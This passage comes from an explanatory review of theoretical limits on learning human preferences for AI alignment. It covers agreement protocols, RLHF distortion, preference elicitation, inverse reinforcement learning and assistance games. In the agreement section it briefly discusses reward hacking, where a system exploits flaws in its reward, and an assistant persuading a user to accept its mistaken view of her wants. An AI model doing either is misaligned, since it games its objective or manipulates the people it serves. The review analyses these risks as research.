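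Suppose the ferry sails only if the sea is calm and the crew turns up, and each has an independent 50% chance. Ana knows the sea is calm, so she puts the chance of sailing at 50%. Ben knows the crew is ill, so he puts it at zero. When Ben announces his estimate, Ana can infer that the crew won't turn up, and she lowers her own estimate to zero.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that Ana and Ben can nearly agree after a limited number of messages, however much each of them knows. They take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, the estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Two-bit messages are enough.

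The proof tracks the average square of the estimates. When Ana announces an estimate $a$, Ben combines it with what he already knows and reaches a new estimate $b$. Across all the situations in which Ana would announce $a$, Ben's new estimates must average $a$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2].$$

If the two estimates still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability above $\delta$, the last term is greater than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The same is true when Ben speaks and Ana listens. So each message raises the average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, and the average square can never exceed 1.

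In this model, if Ben puts the chance of something at 5% and Ana tells him she puts it at 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. In a real conversation, most people would expect a much smaller change. Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the more important question is why people's priors differ.

### Many agents without a common prior

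Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and allows many agents, human or artificial, and many objectives. Each objective is a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The $N$ agents have succeeded when, for each of the $M$ objectives and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

$$\Pr\big(|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta.$$

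The table gives the main results up to constant factors. $D$ is the number of states, and $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

| Agents and method | Result |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing, any method | At least $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in the worst case |
| Unlimited computing, restricted methods | At least $MN^2\,(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits in the worst case |
| Unlimited computing, Nayebi's method | At most $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages |
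| Limited computing, a method based on sampling | At most a time that is exponential in $D$, $N$ and $M$ |

The general lower bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives and the square of the number of agents, unlike Nisan and Segal's bound for splitting items, which grows exponentially with the number of items. For five objectives, 1,000 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is $5 \times 1{,}000^2 \times \log_2 100$, or about 33 million bits. That is 4 megabytes, about the size of a large photograph. Nayebi describes the bound as showing that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but it becomes exponential only if there are exponentially many objectives or agents. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, that makes about a billion objectives, and the bound for 1,000 agents rises to about 890 terabytes.

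Even the factor $N^2$ is open to doubt. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), derives it by multiplying the cost for two agents by the number of pairs. But one message can help many pairs at once. Suppose 1,000 people each know one number and want to agree on the average. One person can collect numbers from the other 999 and send each of them the average. This takes 1,998 short messages, although there are 499,500 pairs.

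The larger lower bound, with the factor $D$, applies to agents who first construct a common prior in a particular way and for whom each bit exchanged can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor. With 30 yes-or-no facts and $\nu = 0.1$, the bound for five objectives and 1,000 agents is about 67 terabytes. Agents who reach agreement in some other way might need to exchange much less.

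Nayebi calls the upper and lower bounds closely matched, up to polynomial terms. Those terms can be enormous. For five objectives, 1,000 agents and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the upper bound is about $10^{31}$ messages. The factor $N^7$ arises because Nayebi assumes that messages may have to travel around a ring of agents and allows each pair a failure probability of only $\delta/N^2$. (Aaronson's own bound for many agents has $1/\delta$ where Nayebi uses $1/\delta^2$, which would reduce $N^7$ to $N^5$.)

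### Agents with limited computing

Perfect Bayesian reasoning can require far too much computing, so Nayebi also studies agents who estimate probabilities by sampling possible states. In one example, two such agents have a common prior and a single objective, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/2$. The number of samples and evaluations comes to about $10^{10^{13.3}}$, which has some 19 trillion digits. Nayebi notes that this is far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

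This figure is an upper bound on the running time of one method, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the agents could agree immediately by both answering 0.5. The long running time comes from an additional requirement that Nayebi adapts from Aaronson: even an observer with unlimited computing power must find it hard to tell the agents' conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The formula also contains $N^{21}$ in an exponent, which multiplies that exponent by about two million for two agents. Aaronson's earlier bound for two agents has an exponent of order $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, or 512 in this example before constants, and Aaronson expected that further work could improve it considerably.

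Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods based on sampling. If two agents' priors differ by $\nu$, they may have to draw order $1/\nu$ samples before sending their first message. The bound becomes exponential in $D$ when $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$, which is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for 100 states. This difference changes the expected score of any objective by no more than that amount, so ignoring it would have no practical effect on agreement within 0.01.

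The bound is more relevant to moderately rare dangers. Finding a state with a probability of one in a million takes about a million random samples, just as the assistant had to go through many questions to find the few about visas. Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable when there are many states and few samples, but the theorem shows only that random sampling misses rare states. Whether a system exploits the resulting errors depends on whether it finds them and whether developers search for dangerous states more effectively than by random sampling.

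*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the exponential computation by requiring participants to be *calibrated* instead of perfect reasoners. If Ana is calibrated, the ferry sails on 70% of the days when she puts the chance at 70%.

Calibration can lead to agreement, as a simple example shows. Suppose that on many days Ana says the ferry has a 70% chance of sailing and Ben replies 50%. At least one of them is wrong by 10 percentage points or more, whatever share of those days the ferry sails on. A record of past days will show who, and correcting the error reduces that person's average squared error on such days by at least 0.01. Squared error can't fall below zero, so they can't keep making large corrections forever.

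*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) states that Collina and colleagues' results generalise Aaronson's without any assumptions about probability distributions. It also gives protocols in which the amount of communication doesn't depend on the dimension of the data. However, calibration requires outcomes to check predictions against. Ana and Ben can see whether the ferry sailed, but there may be no comparable record of whether an AI system's answer was harmless.

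### Why study ideal agents, and why agreement?

Nayebi defends these bounds as describing the best case. If agreement is inefficient even for perfectly rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power and clear messages, then noise, limited reasoning and deception can only make it harder. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi concludes that developers should avoid anything that is inefficient in this ideal setting. Nayebi recommends that they use small sets of objectives suited to each task, such as those for a coding agent, or objectives that almost everyone accepts, such as keeping humans in control, and that they concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

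This is good advice whether or not the bounds are large. The best-case argument works only for bounds that cover every method, and the only such bound here is the 4 megabytes. The larger lower bounds cover only particular methods, and agents with limited abilities may use shortcuts that those methods exclude.

A system learning from people also probably doesn't need mutual agreement. The definition requires every pair of agents to agree, including every pair of people, but an assistant can learn that Ana likes quiet and Ben likes crowds without either changing their mind. If Ana can rate how well each of five objectives has been met, a rating accurate to 1% takes seven bits. Collecting five ratings from each of 1,000 people then takes 35,000 bits, about a thousandth of Nayebi's bound.

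Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose a holiday will go well if exactly one of Ana and Ben brings a car, and badly otherwise. Each knows their own plans and thinks the other is equally likely to bring a car or not. Both put the chance of a good holiday at 50%, so they agree at once, although together they know enough to work out the answer. Aaronson notes that this kind of analysis ignores whether the agreed estimate matches reality. An assistant could also satisfy the definition by persuading Ana to accept its mistaken view of what she wants.

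Agreement is a better model when both sides have evidence about the same facts, such as whether a piece of software is secure. Nayebi's framework can also cover cases where the two sides agree on which action is best, without having to agree on the exact value of each action.

### The claim of a trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position*, a paper on the complexity of perfect alignment, that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. They illustrate this with a response that labellers in San Francisco find helpfully direct and labellers in Tokyo find rude. Collecting labels from both groups makes the data less consistent. If developers respond by keeping the model closer to its starting point, they may erase the minority's view.

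They claim that being both representative and robust for a global population takes at least on the order of $2^d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. For $d = 50$, this is about $10^{15}$. They say they prove this but only sketch the argument, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that worst-case reasoning may overstate the computation needed. The full formula also divides by $n$, which they use elsewhere for population size, so it implies that a larger population would make the task easier.

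Sahoo and colleagues' definitions don't seem to require exponential effort. They call a policy representative if the learned estimate of its average value to people is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average. If values lie between 0 and 1, then by a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues say 10 to 100 million samples are necessary. Finding a good policy can take more data than evaluating one, but nothing in the definition makes the amount of data needed grow with the population.

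The definition also fails to capture the problem in the paper's own example. If a policy is worth 1 to 90% of people and 0 to the rest, its average value is 0.9, so an estimate of exactly 0.9 makes the policy perfectly representative by this definition, even though the policy is worthless to one person in ten.

### One reward for people who differ

Standard RLHF fits a single reward function to everyone's labels. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe this function as the utility function of a "mythical" user and ask how well a model trained for this user serves real people on average.

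Their measure is *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility that the trained model achieves. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with gaps in utility multiplied by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose $\beta = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so that a person picks something worth 1 over something worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

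An example with 20 destinations shows how pooling loses information. For 18.7% of travellers, the coast is worth 1 and every other destination is worth 0. For the remaining travellers, the coast is worth 0 and every other destination is worth 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the coast, while the majority chooses against it only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. The coast therefore wins exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other destination.

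If each traveller answers only one question, no method can tell from these votes that the coast has the highest average utility, 0.187 compared with 0.081 for each other destination. A method therefore has to guess, and it will usually choose one of the others and lose more than half of the possible average utility, however many travellers vote.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

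$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.34 for $\beta = \ln 99$. The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. If the chance of voting for an option rose in a straight line with its utility, adding up votes would give the option with the highest average utility. But the curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong doesn't produce ten times the lead in votes. In the example, the minority's lead for the coast is 98 percentage points, and the majority's lead against it is 23.

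Some methods come close to this limit and others do much worse. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a von Neumann winner among the allowed policies. For large $\beta$, its distortion is about $\beta/2$, the lowest possible, even when the model has to stay close to the base model. Without that restriction, RLHF and DPO can have a distortion of about $\beta$. With it, their distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

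Random errors help here too. In the older theory of voting, where people always vote for the option they prefer, distortion has to grow with the number of options. With Bradley–Terry errors, the distortion of the best methods doesn't depend on the number of options.

### Finding the hidden groups

A developer might try to recover the groups from the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three responses rather than pairwise comparisons alone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites related work by Chidambaram and colleagues on what different forms of feedback can identify.

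Two populations can have different preferences but identical pairwise vote totals, even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that in one, half the people rank the coast first, the mountains second and the city last, and the other half have the reverse order. In the other, all six orders are equally common. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both. But if people choose their favourite of the three, nobody in the first population picks the mountains, compared with a third of people in the second. Two comparisons from the same person can also help distinguish the populations. In the first, everyone who prefers the coast to the mountains also prefers the mountains to the city, but in the second only a third of them do. Developers lose this information if they don't record which comparisons came from the same person.

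A tied vote may not mean that people differ. When labellers have to pick one side, their answers can hide indifference or some other reply. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* examines when data can distinguish such answers from lasting differences between people. If half of travellers love the coast and half love the mountains, the assistant should find out which kind of traveller it is serving, but it doesn't need to if everyone is indifferent. Letting people say they are indifferent would help distinguish these cases.

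Researchers often account for differences between labellers by giving each one a separate reliability score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that this can be too simple because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. Such a score also treats disagreement as a difference in accuracy, when people may want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI responses were subjective and depended on context. The paper adds that even methods designed for diverse preferences can fail if they select only one of several acceptable answers.

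An assistant that knows the groups still needs a way to weigh them. In the example with 20 destinations, sending everyone to the coast gives the highest average utility of any single policy, 0.187, but the majority gets nothing. MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, instead maximises the utility of the worst-off group. It would send a random 9% of travellers to the coast and the others elsewhere, which gives each group an expected utility of 0.09. If the assistant can learn each traveller's group, it can send all of them somewhere they like, which raises the average to 0.27 without requiring the two groups to agree.

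## Acting well without learning everything

An assistant that only has to book Ana a good holiday can stop asking questions long before it knows her utility function. It needs to learn only the preferences that would change which holiday it books.

Suppose three holidays cost the same. Ana would pay $w$ euros for full warmth and $q$ euros for complete quiet, and the assistant knows only that each amount is between 0 and 100.

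| Holiday | Warmth | Quiet | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0.2 | $w + 0.2q$ |
| Mountains | 0.2 | 1 | $0.2w + q$ |
| City | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5w + 0.5q$ |

The assistant asks Ana whether she prefers the coast or the mountains. If she says the coast, $w$ is at least as large as $q$. The coast is then worth at least the average of the coast and the mountains, $0.6w + 0.6q$, which is never less than the city's value. One question has settled the choice, although the assistant still doesn't know whether Ana would pay €100 for warmth and nothing for quiet, or €60 for warmth and €59 for quiet. Learning both amounts to within a euro would take about 12 yes-or-no questions.

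Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, give other reasons why partial information can be enough. Ana's opinion of unavailable holidays doesn't matter, and the last few questions may improve the choice too little to justify the effort of answering them.

Stopping early helps only if a few answers can separate the good options from the rest. A few answers aren't enough if only one of 155 million groups of activities would delight Ana and the assistant has to ask about the groups one at a time. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves a similar result for finding the best outcome for two people together. If the only assumption is that improving on an objective never makes an outcome worse, the number of comparisons needed can grow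 exponentially with the number of objectives.

### Minimax regret

Boutilier and colleagues decide when to stop by calculating how much the assistant could still lose. Let $U$ be the set of utility functions that fit Ana's answers so far, and $X$ the set of available options. The *maximum regret* of an option and the *minimax regret* are

$$MR(x;U) = \max_{u \in U}\,\max_{x' \in X}\,[u(x') - u(x)], \qquad MMR(U) = \min_{x \in X} MR(x;U).$$

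The assistant recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. As long as this minimax regret is too high, the assistant asks another question, removes the utility functions that don't fit the answer, and recalculates. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) also describes this loop. If the minimax regret reaches zero, the recommendation is certain to be optimal.

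Before the first question, choosing the coast or the mountains could cost Ana up to €80, and choosing the city up to €50. The assistant would therefore recommend the city, although the city can never be better than both the others. Once Ana has chosen the coast over the mountains, the coast's maximum regret is zero.

Other questions would have achieved less. Boutilier and colleagues mainly tested questions that narrow the range of one number, such as "Would you pay more than €50 for warmth?" In the example, either answer lowers the minimax regret only from €50 to €40. One of their strategies always asks about the number with the widest range. This strategy has the best theoretical guarantee, but it could ask how much Ana likes skiing when none of the holidays offers it. A strategy that concentrates on numbers relevant to the current recommendation worked much better in their experiments.

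*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) notes that computing minimax regret directly is often infeasible because the possible decisions and utility functions are too complex. Boutilier and colleagues therefore assume that utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few features. For 30 yes-or-no features and 29 terms of two features each, 116 numbers are enough to specify the utility function. They then find the minimax regret with mixed integer programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. These can still take exponential time to solve.

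The heart transplant paper points out that this approach limits the loss once the answers are in, but doesn't limit the number of questions in advance. The paper's own method, which aims to learn all the weights accurately, took an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) for 26 people with six weights each. People who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, so stopping early could produce an answer for people who would otherwise quit. In simulations, the paper's method needed fewer questions than minimax regret, but both had to recover the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how soon minimax regret could have settled a single decision.

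Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, also aim only to find the best choice, here the best AI model for each prompt. Their method chooses which pairs of models to compare based on how uncertain each comparison is, and it needed significantly fewer comparisons than choosing pairs uniformly at random.

### When another question is worth its cost

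Minimax regret does not account for how likely each utility function is or how much effort a question takes. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, accounts for both by treating elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). This is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state and has to act on the probabilities of the possible states. The hidden state is Ana's utility function, which never changes. The assistant can ask a question $q$, which carries a penalty $c(q)$, or make a decision $d$, which ends the process.

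Let $P$ be the assistant's current probabilities for Ana's utility functions, $EU(d,P)$ the expected utility of decision $d$, and $P_r$ the updated probabilities after answer $r$. The value of being in position $P$ is

$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q) + \gamma\sum_r \Pr(r \mid q,P)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The assistant stops when the first term is at least as large as the second, because no question is then worth its cost.

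Under a simpler rule, the assistant considers only the next question and asks it if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost. Boutilier shows that an assistant following this rule can stop too soon. Suppose the coast is worth 6 to Ana, and an adventure package is worth 10 if she likes both diving and climbing and 0 otherwise. If there is an independent 50% chance that she likes each activity, the package has an expected value of 2.5. Learning that she likes one of them raises this to only 5, so the assistant would still book the coast, and neither question seems worth asking on its own. But there is a 25% chance that she likes both, in which case the package is better by 4, so asking about both gains 1 on average. If each question costs 0.2 and the assistant asks the second only after a yes to the first, the expected cost is 0.3, which leaves a net gain of 0.7.

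Planning ahead like this takes a lot of computation. With 100 possible questions and two answers to each, there are 200 cases to consider one question ahead and eight million three questions ahead. Even when everything is finite, solving a POMDP exactly over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. Boutilier's version is also continuous, because utilities can take any value and the questions include gambles with any odds. Standard methods therefore don't apply, so Boutilier approximates the value of each kind of question instead. Most of this computation can be done before the conversation starts, so that the assistant can choose its questions quickly.

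### Counting corrections

An assistant could also skip the questions and let Ana correct it when it goes wrong. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as a reward for parking a car. The person also has a reward function that the agent doesn't know and that stays the same across tasks. It might include courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and if the policy's loss is more than $\varepsilon$, the person demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to keep the number of corrections small.

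If the agent can design the tasks, it can learn the lasting reward to within $\varepsilon$, up to an added constant, from on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations. In the tasks that Amin and colleagues construct, the person can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state. Her choice in each state shows whether that state's total reward is above or below the reference state's. The agent then adjusts the known part of the reward and repeats the test, which halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations give each one to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, but the number of choices in each demonstration does. With 100 states, the seven demonstrations contain 693 choices.

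If the agent cannot choose the tasks, it may never learn the reward. The same task might come up every day, and one demonstration would then be enough to avoid all further mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that for rewards with $d$ unknown weights, the total number of corrections is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon},$$

however many tasks there are and whatever order they come in. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 1,571.

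Their method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in $d$ dimensions, that contains all the weights still possible. The agent acts as if the weights at the centre were correct. When the person corrects it, her policy must be better than the agent's under the true weights, but it is no better under the central ones, so the agent can discard half of the ellipsoid. It then draws a new ellipsoid around the remaining half. When $d = 10$, the new ellipsoid's volume is at least 4.4% smaller than the old one's. The agent never discards weights very close to the true ones, so the shrinking has to end. If the agent makes no mistakes, it discards nothing, and any weights that haven't affected its performance can remain unknown.

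No method can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ corrections. In the proof, an adversary tests one weight at a time and sets each task so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. For the same example, this lower bound is roughly 33 corrections, far below the upper bound.

These figures assume that each correction reveals how often the best policy visits every state. If the person demonstrates only one sequence of actions, starting where the agent went wrong, chance events can make the demonstration misleading, so the agent has to combine several corrections before each update. For ten states, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, the formula gives 39 corrections per update.

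### Assistance games

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the person helps only after the assistant makes a mistake. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets the person and the assistant act throughout. In this model, now usually called an *assistance game*, both receive the same reward, but only the person knows its parameters $\theta$. This gives her a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn.

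In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the assistant, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. An assistant that assumes she is acting optimally on her own concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth 0.04 less, but an assistant that understands this as a signal that she values both almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Acting optimally on her own is therefore not the best way to show what she wants.

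Finding the best pair of policies can be extremely hard when each side has private information. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), solving an ordinary Markov decision process takes polynomial time, a POMDP takes essentially exponential time, and a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents each see only part of the situation, takes essentially doubly exponential time. The decentralised problem is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

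Assistance games are easier because the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce them to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule that tells the person what to do for each possible $\theta$. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible $\theta$. But if the person has $|A^H|$ actions, the assistant $|A^R|$ and there are $|\Theta|$ possible rewards, the coordinator has

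$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$$

options at every step. With five actions each and ten possible rewards, that is about 49 million.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removes the exponential factor. The person knows $\theta$, so once the planner has a candidate plan for the assistant, it can calculate her best response directly instead of trying every rule. The planner then has to search over only the assistant's five actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. The problem is still a POMDP, so larger games still require a lot of computation.

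The solutions also depend on people choosing informative actions. In a version with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the simulated person did this, about 70% when she chose the best actions for working alone, and about 40% when she also made random errors.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem. Their assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, barely helped. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from very noisy rewards.

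AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which type of block belongs in each position, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. With 1,100 positions and ten types of block, the network has to estimate 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each possible house. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with PPO built 7%. In a study, real players rated a version of AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

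The method doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy, and it avoids the worst case partly because houses follow regular patterns. It also needs a realistic model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from 18 sessions with five people, who could see an exact blueprint of the house they were supposed to build. People often have a much vaguer idea of what they want.

### When unanswered questions start to matter

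Suppose the coast sells out after Ana has said that she prefers it to the mountains. Her answer implies that $w$ is at least as large as $q$, but it doesn't settle whether the mountains are better than the city. The minimax regret rises from zero to €20, although Ana's tastes haven't changed. If the assistant has kept the full set of possible weights, it can detect the problem and ask another question. If it has stored only "book the coast", it has no information about how the mountains compare with the city.

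Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, describe the same difficulty with robots that physically assist people. Many methods find the settings a user prefers without learning why, so changing the device or its controls usually requires new trials with the user. In simulation, Park and Collins tested an alternative that learns which outcomes the user values and how the settings affect them.

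More power can also make old questions relevant. Suppose the assistant gains the ability to design holidays with any mix of features. To fix the scale, let Ana's true weights $u$, the assistant's estimate $\hat u$ and every possible mix be vectors of length 1. The best mix by the assistant's estimate is $\hat u$ itself, and choosing it costs Ana

$$1 - \hat u^\top u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat u - u\|^2.$$

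To guarantee a small loss, the assistant must now estimate all of her weights accurately. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* uses this equation to show that low regret over all such mixes guarantees an accurate estimate of the weights. Low regret over one particular set of policies doesn't guarantee this, and generally doesn't carry over to another set. The paper elicits all six weights because the supply of donor hearts and the feasible policies can change.

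Corrections can fill such gaps as they appear, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, but only if the person notices each serious mistake and can still do something about it. Amin and colleagues' bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes over its lifetime, but not when it makes them. Any of them could come just after the agent gains new powers, when a single mistake may do the most damage.

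## Which limits constrain real systems

Whether a lower bound matters in practice depends on how many answers developers can collect and how many their systems turn out to need.

### Labels from many people

The largest collections of comparisons now contain millions of pairs, and language models supply most of the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. At a minute per pair, one person working full time would need about 217 years to judge the 26 million, so people checked only part of a first batch of about a million. Language models labelled the rest of that batch, with similar human-judged pairs as examples. Programs then filtered and relabelled the remaining millions without human help.

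These counts don't measure how many questions it takes to learn one person's utility function, because the labels come from many people and cover subjects from small talk to programming.

The table shows how often four models picked the better response on three benchmarks. A coin toss would be right about half the time.

| Model | RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | PPE Preference (people's votes) | JudgeBench (difficult questions) |
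|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 95.1% | 64.2% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 85.2% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 70.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, simply asked to judge | 86.7% | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The smallest Skywork model predicted people's votes slightly better than a model more than 100 times its size. Liu and colleagues attribute this to both the careful selection of labels and their number. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% brought no consistent gain on other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

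When voters split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfect model of the average voter predicts a single vote only 60% of the time. If a model predicts 71% of people's votes correctly, some of the 29% it misses may therefore reflect disagreement among voters rather than errors in what it learned.

### Answers from one person

Adapting a system to one person takes far fewer answers. The heart transplant study needed about 40 questions per person to estimate six weights. But each answer can be slow to collect. With the physically assistive robots that Park and Collins study, the user has to try each new setting for about two minutes before comparing it with the previous one.

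They simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes, and counted the comparisons a learner needed to predict a user's choices with 10% error:

| How the learner chose settings | Comparisons | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By expected information about the reward | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By Park and Collins's method | 413 | 13.8 hours |

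The effect of a new setting on a user isn't known in advance, so a question that looks informative may compare the wrong things. Park and Collins's method therefore also favors settings that improve its predictions of outcomes, as long as those predictions will help with later questions. It needed 545 fewer comparisons than random choice, which saved 18.2 hours. With more outcomes to consider, the simpler information rule lost its advantage over random choice and eventually did worse.

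Most of the 413 comparisons were needed to distinguish options with similar rewards. When Park and Collins tested only pairs with a clearer difference in reward, about 50 comparisons were enough, which would take less than two hours. But a learner that assumed a linear reward never reached 10% error, and leaving out an outcome that mattered to the user raised the error sharply. Adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. No real users took part, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with hours of comparisons.

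### What a language model already contains

A pretrained language model needs fewer questions to learn what someone wants because its training text contains a great deal about people's preferences. This gives it a strong prior, so the person's answers only have to select among preferences that are already likely.

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about Ana matter, such as whether she minds stairs. If every combination is equally likely, the assistant needs ten questions. Now suppose a language model can read her request and guess each fact with 95% accuracy, independently of the others. There is a 60% chance that all ten guesses are right, in which case the single question "Is all of this right?" settles everything. By a standard result of information theory, the best possible questionnaire needs between 2.9 and 3.9 questions on average.

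The benchmark results give a rough measure of such a prior. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with people's votes 67.7% of the time when Liu and colleagues simply asked it to judge. The best model in the table reached 70.6% after training on 26 million pairs, so GPT-4o achieved most of that improvement over guessing without those pairs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on human feedback.

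Even a simple prior can save a lot of work, as the model of English spelling did in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' word game.

A prior that helps on average can make unusual people harder to learn about. Suppose five of the ten guesses are wrong for Ana. Her combination then has a prior probability of about one in four million, and the questionnaire that is shortest on average takes about 22 questions to find it, when ten plain questions would have been enough. Noise in her answers makes the problem worse. If the assistant starts out 99% sure that Ana likes crowds, but she picks the quieter holiday 73% of the time, the assistant needs about 11 questions on average to conclude that she probably doesn't.

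The prior can also favour responses that look good over ones that are correct. On JudgeBench's difficult questions, GPT-4o chose the better response only 59.8% of the time, well below its score on people's votes.

### Testing the hardness results

Four questions help to decide whether a hardness result limits real systems:

- Do its hard cases arise naturally?
- Is a nearly best choice easier to find than the exact utility?
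- Does known structure or a prior remove the difficulty?
- Can the learner avoid it by choosing its questions?

Many of the largest bounds come from cases in which each option's value is independent of the others. In such a case, Ana might love the ferry with dinner, hate it with lunch and love it with breakfast. Few people have tastes this irregular, and a language model's prior would give such tastes little weight.

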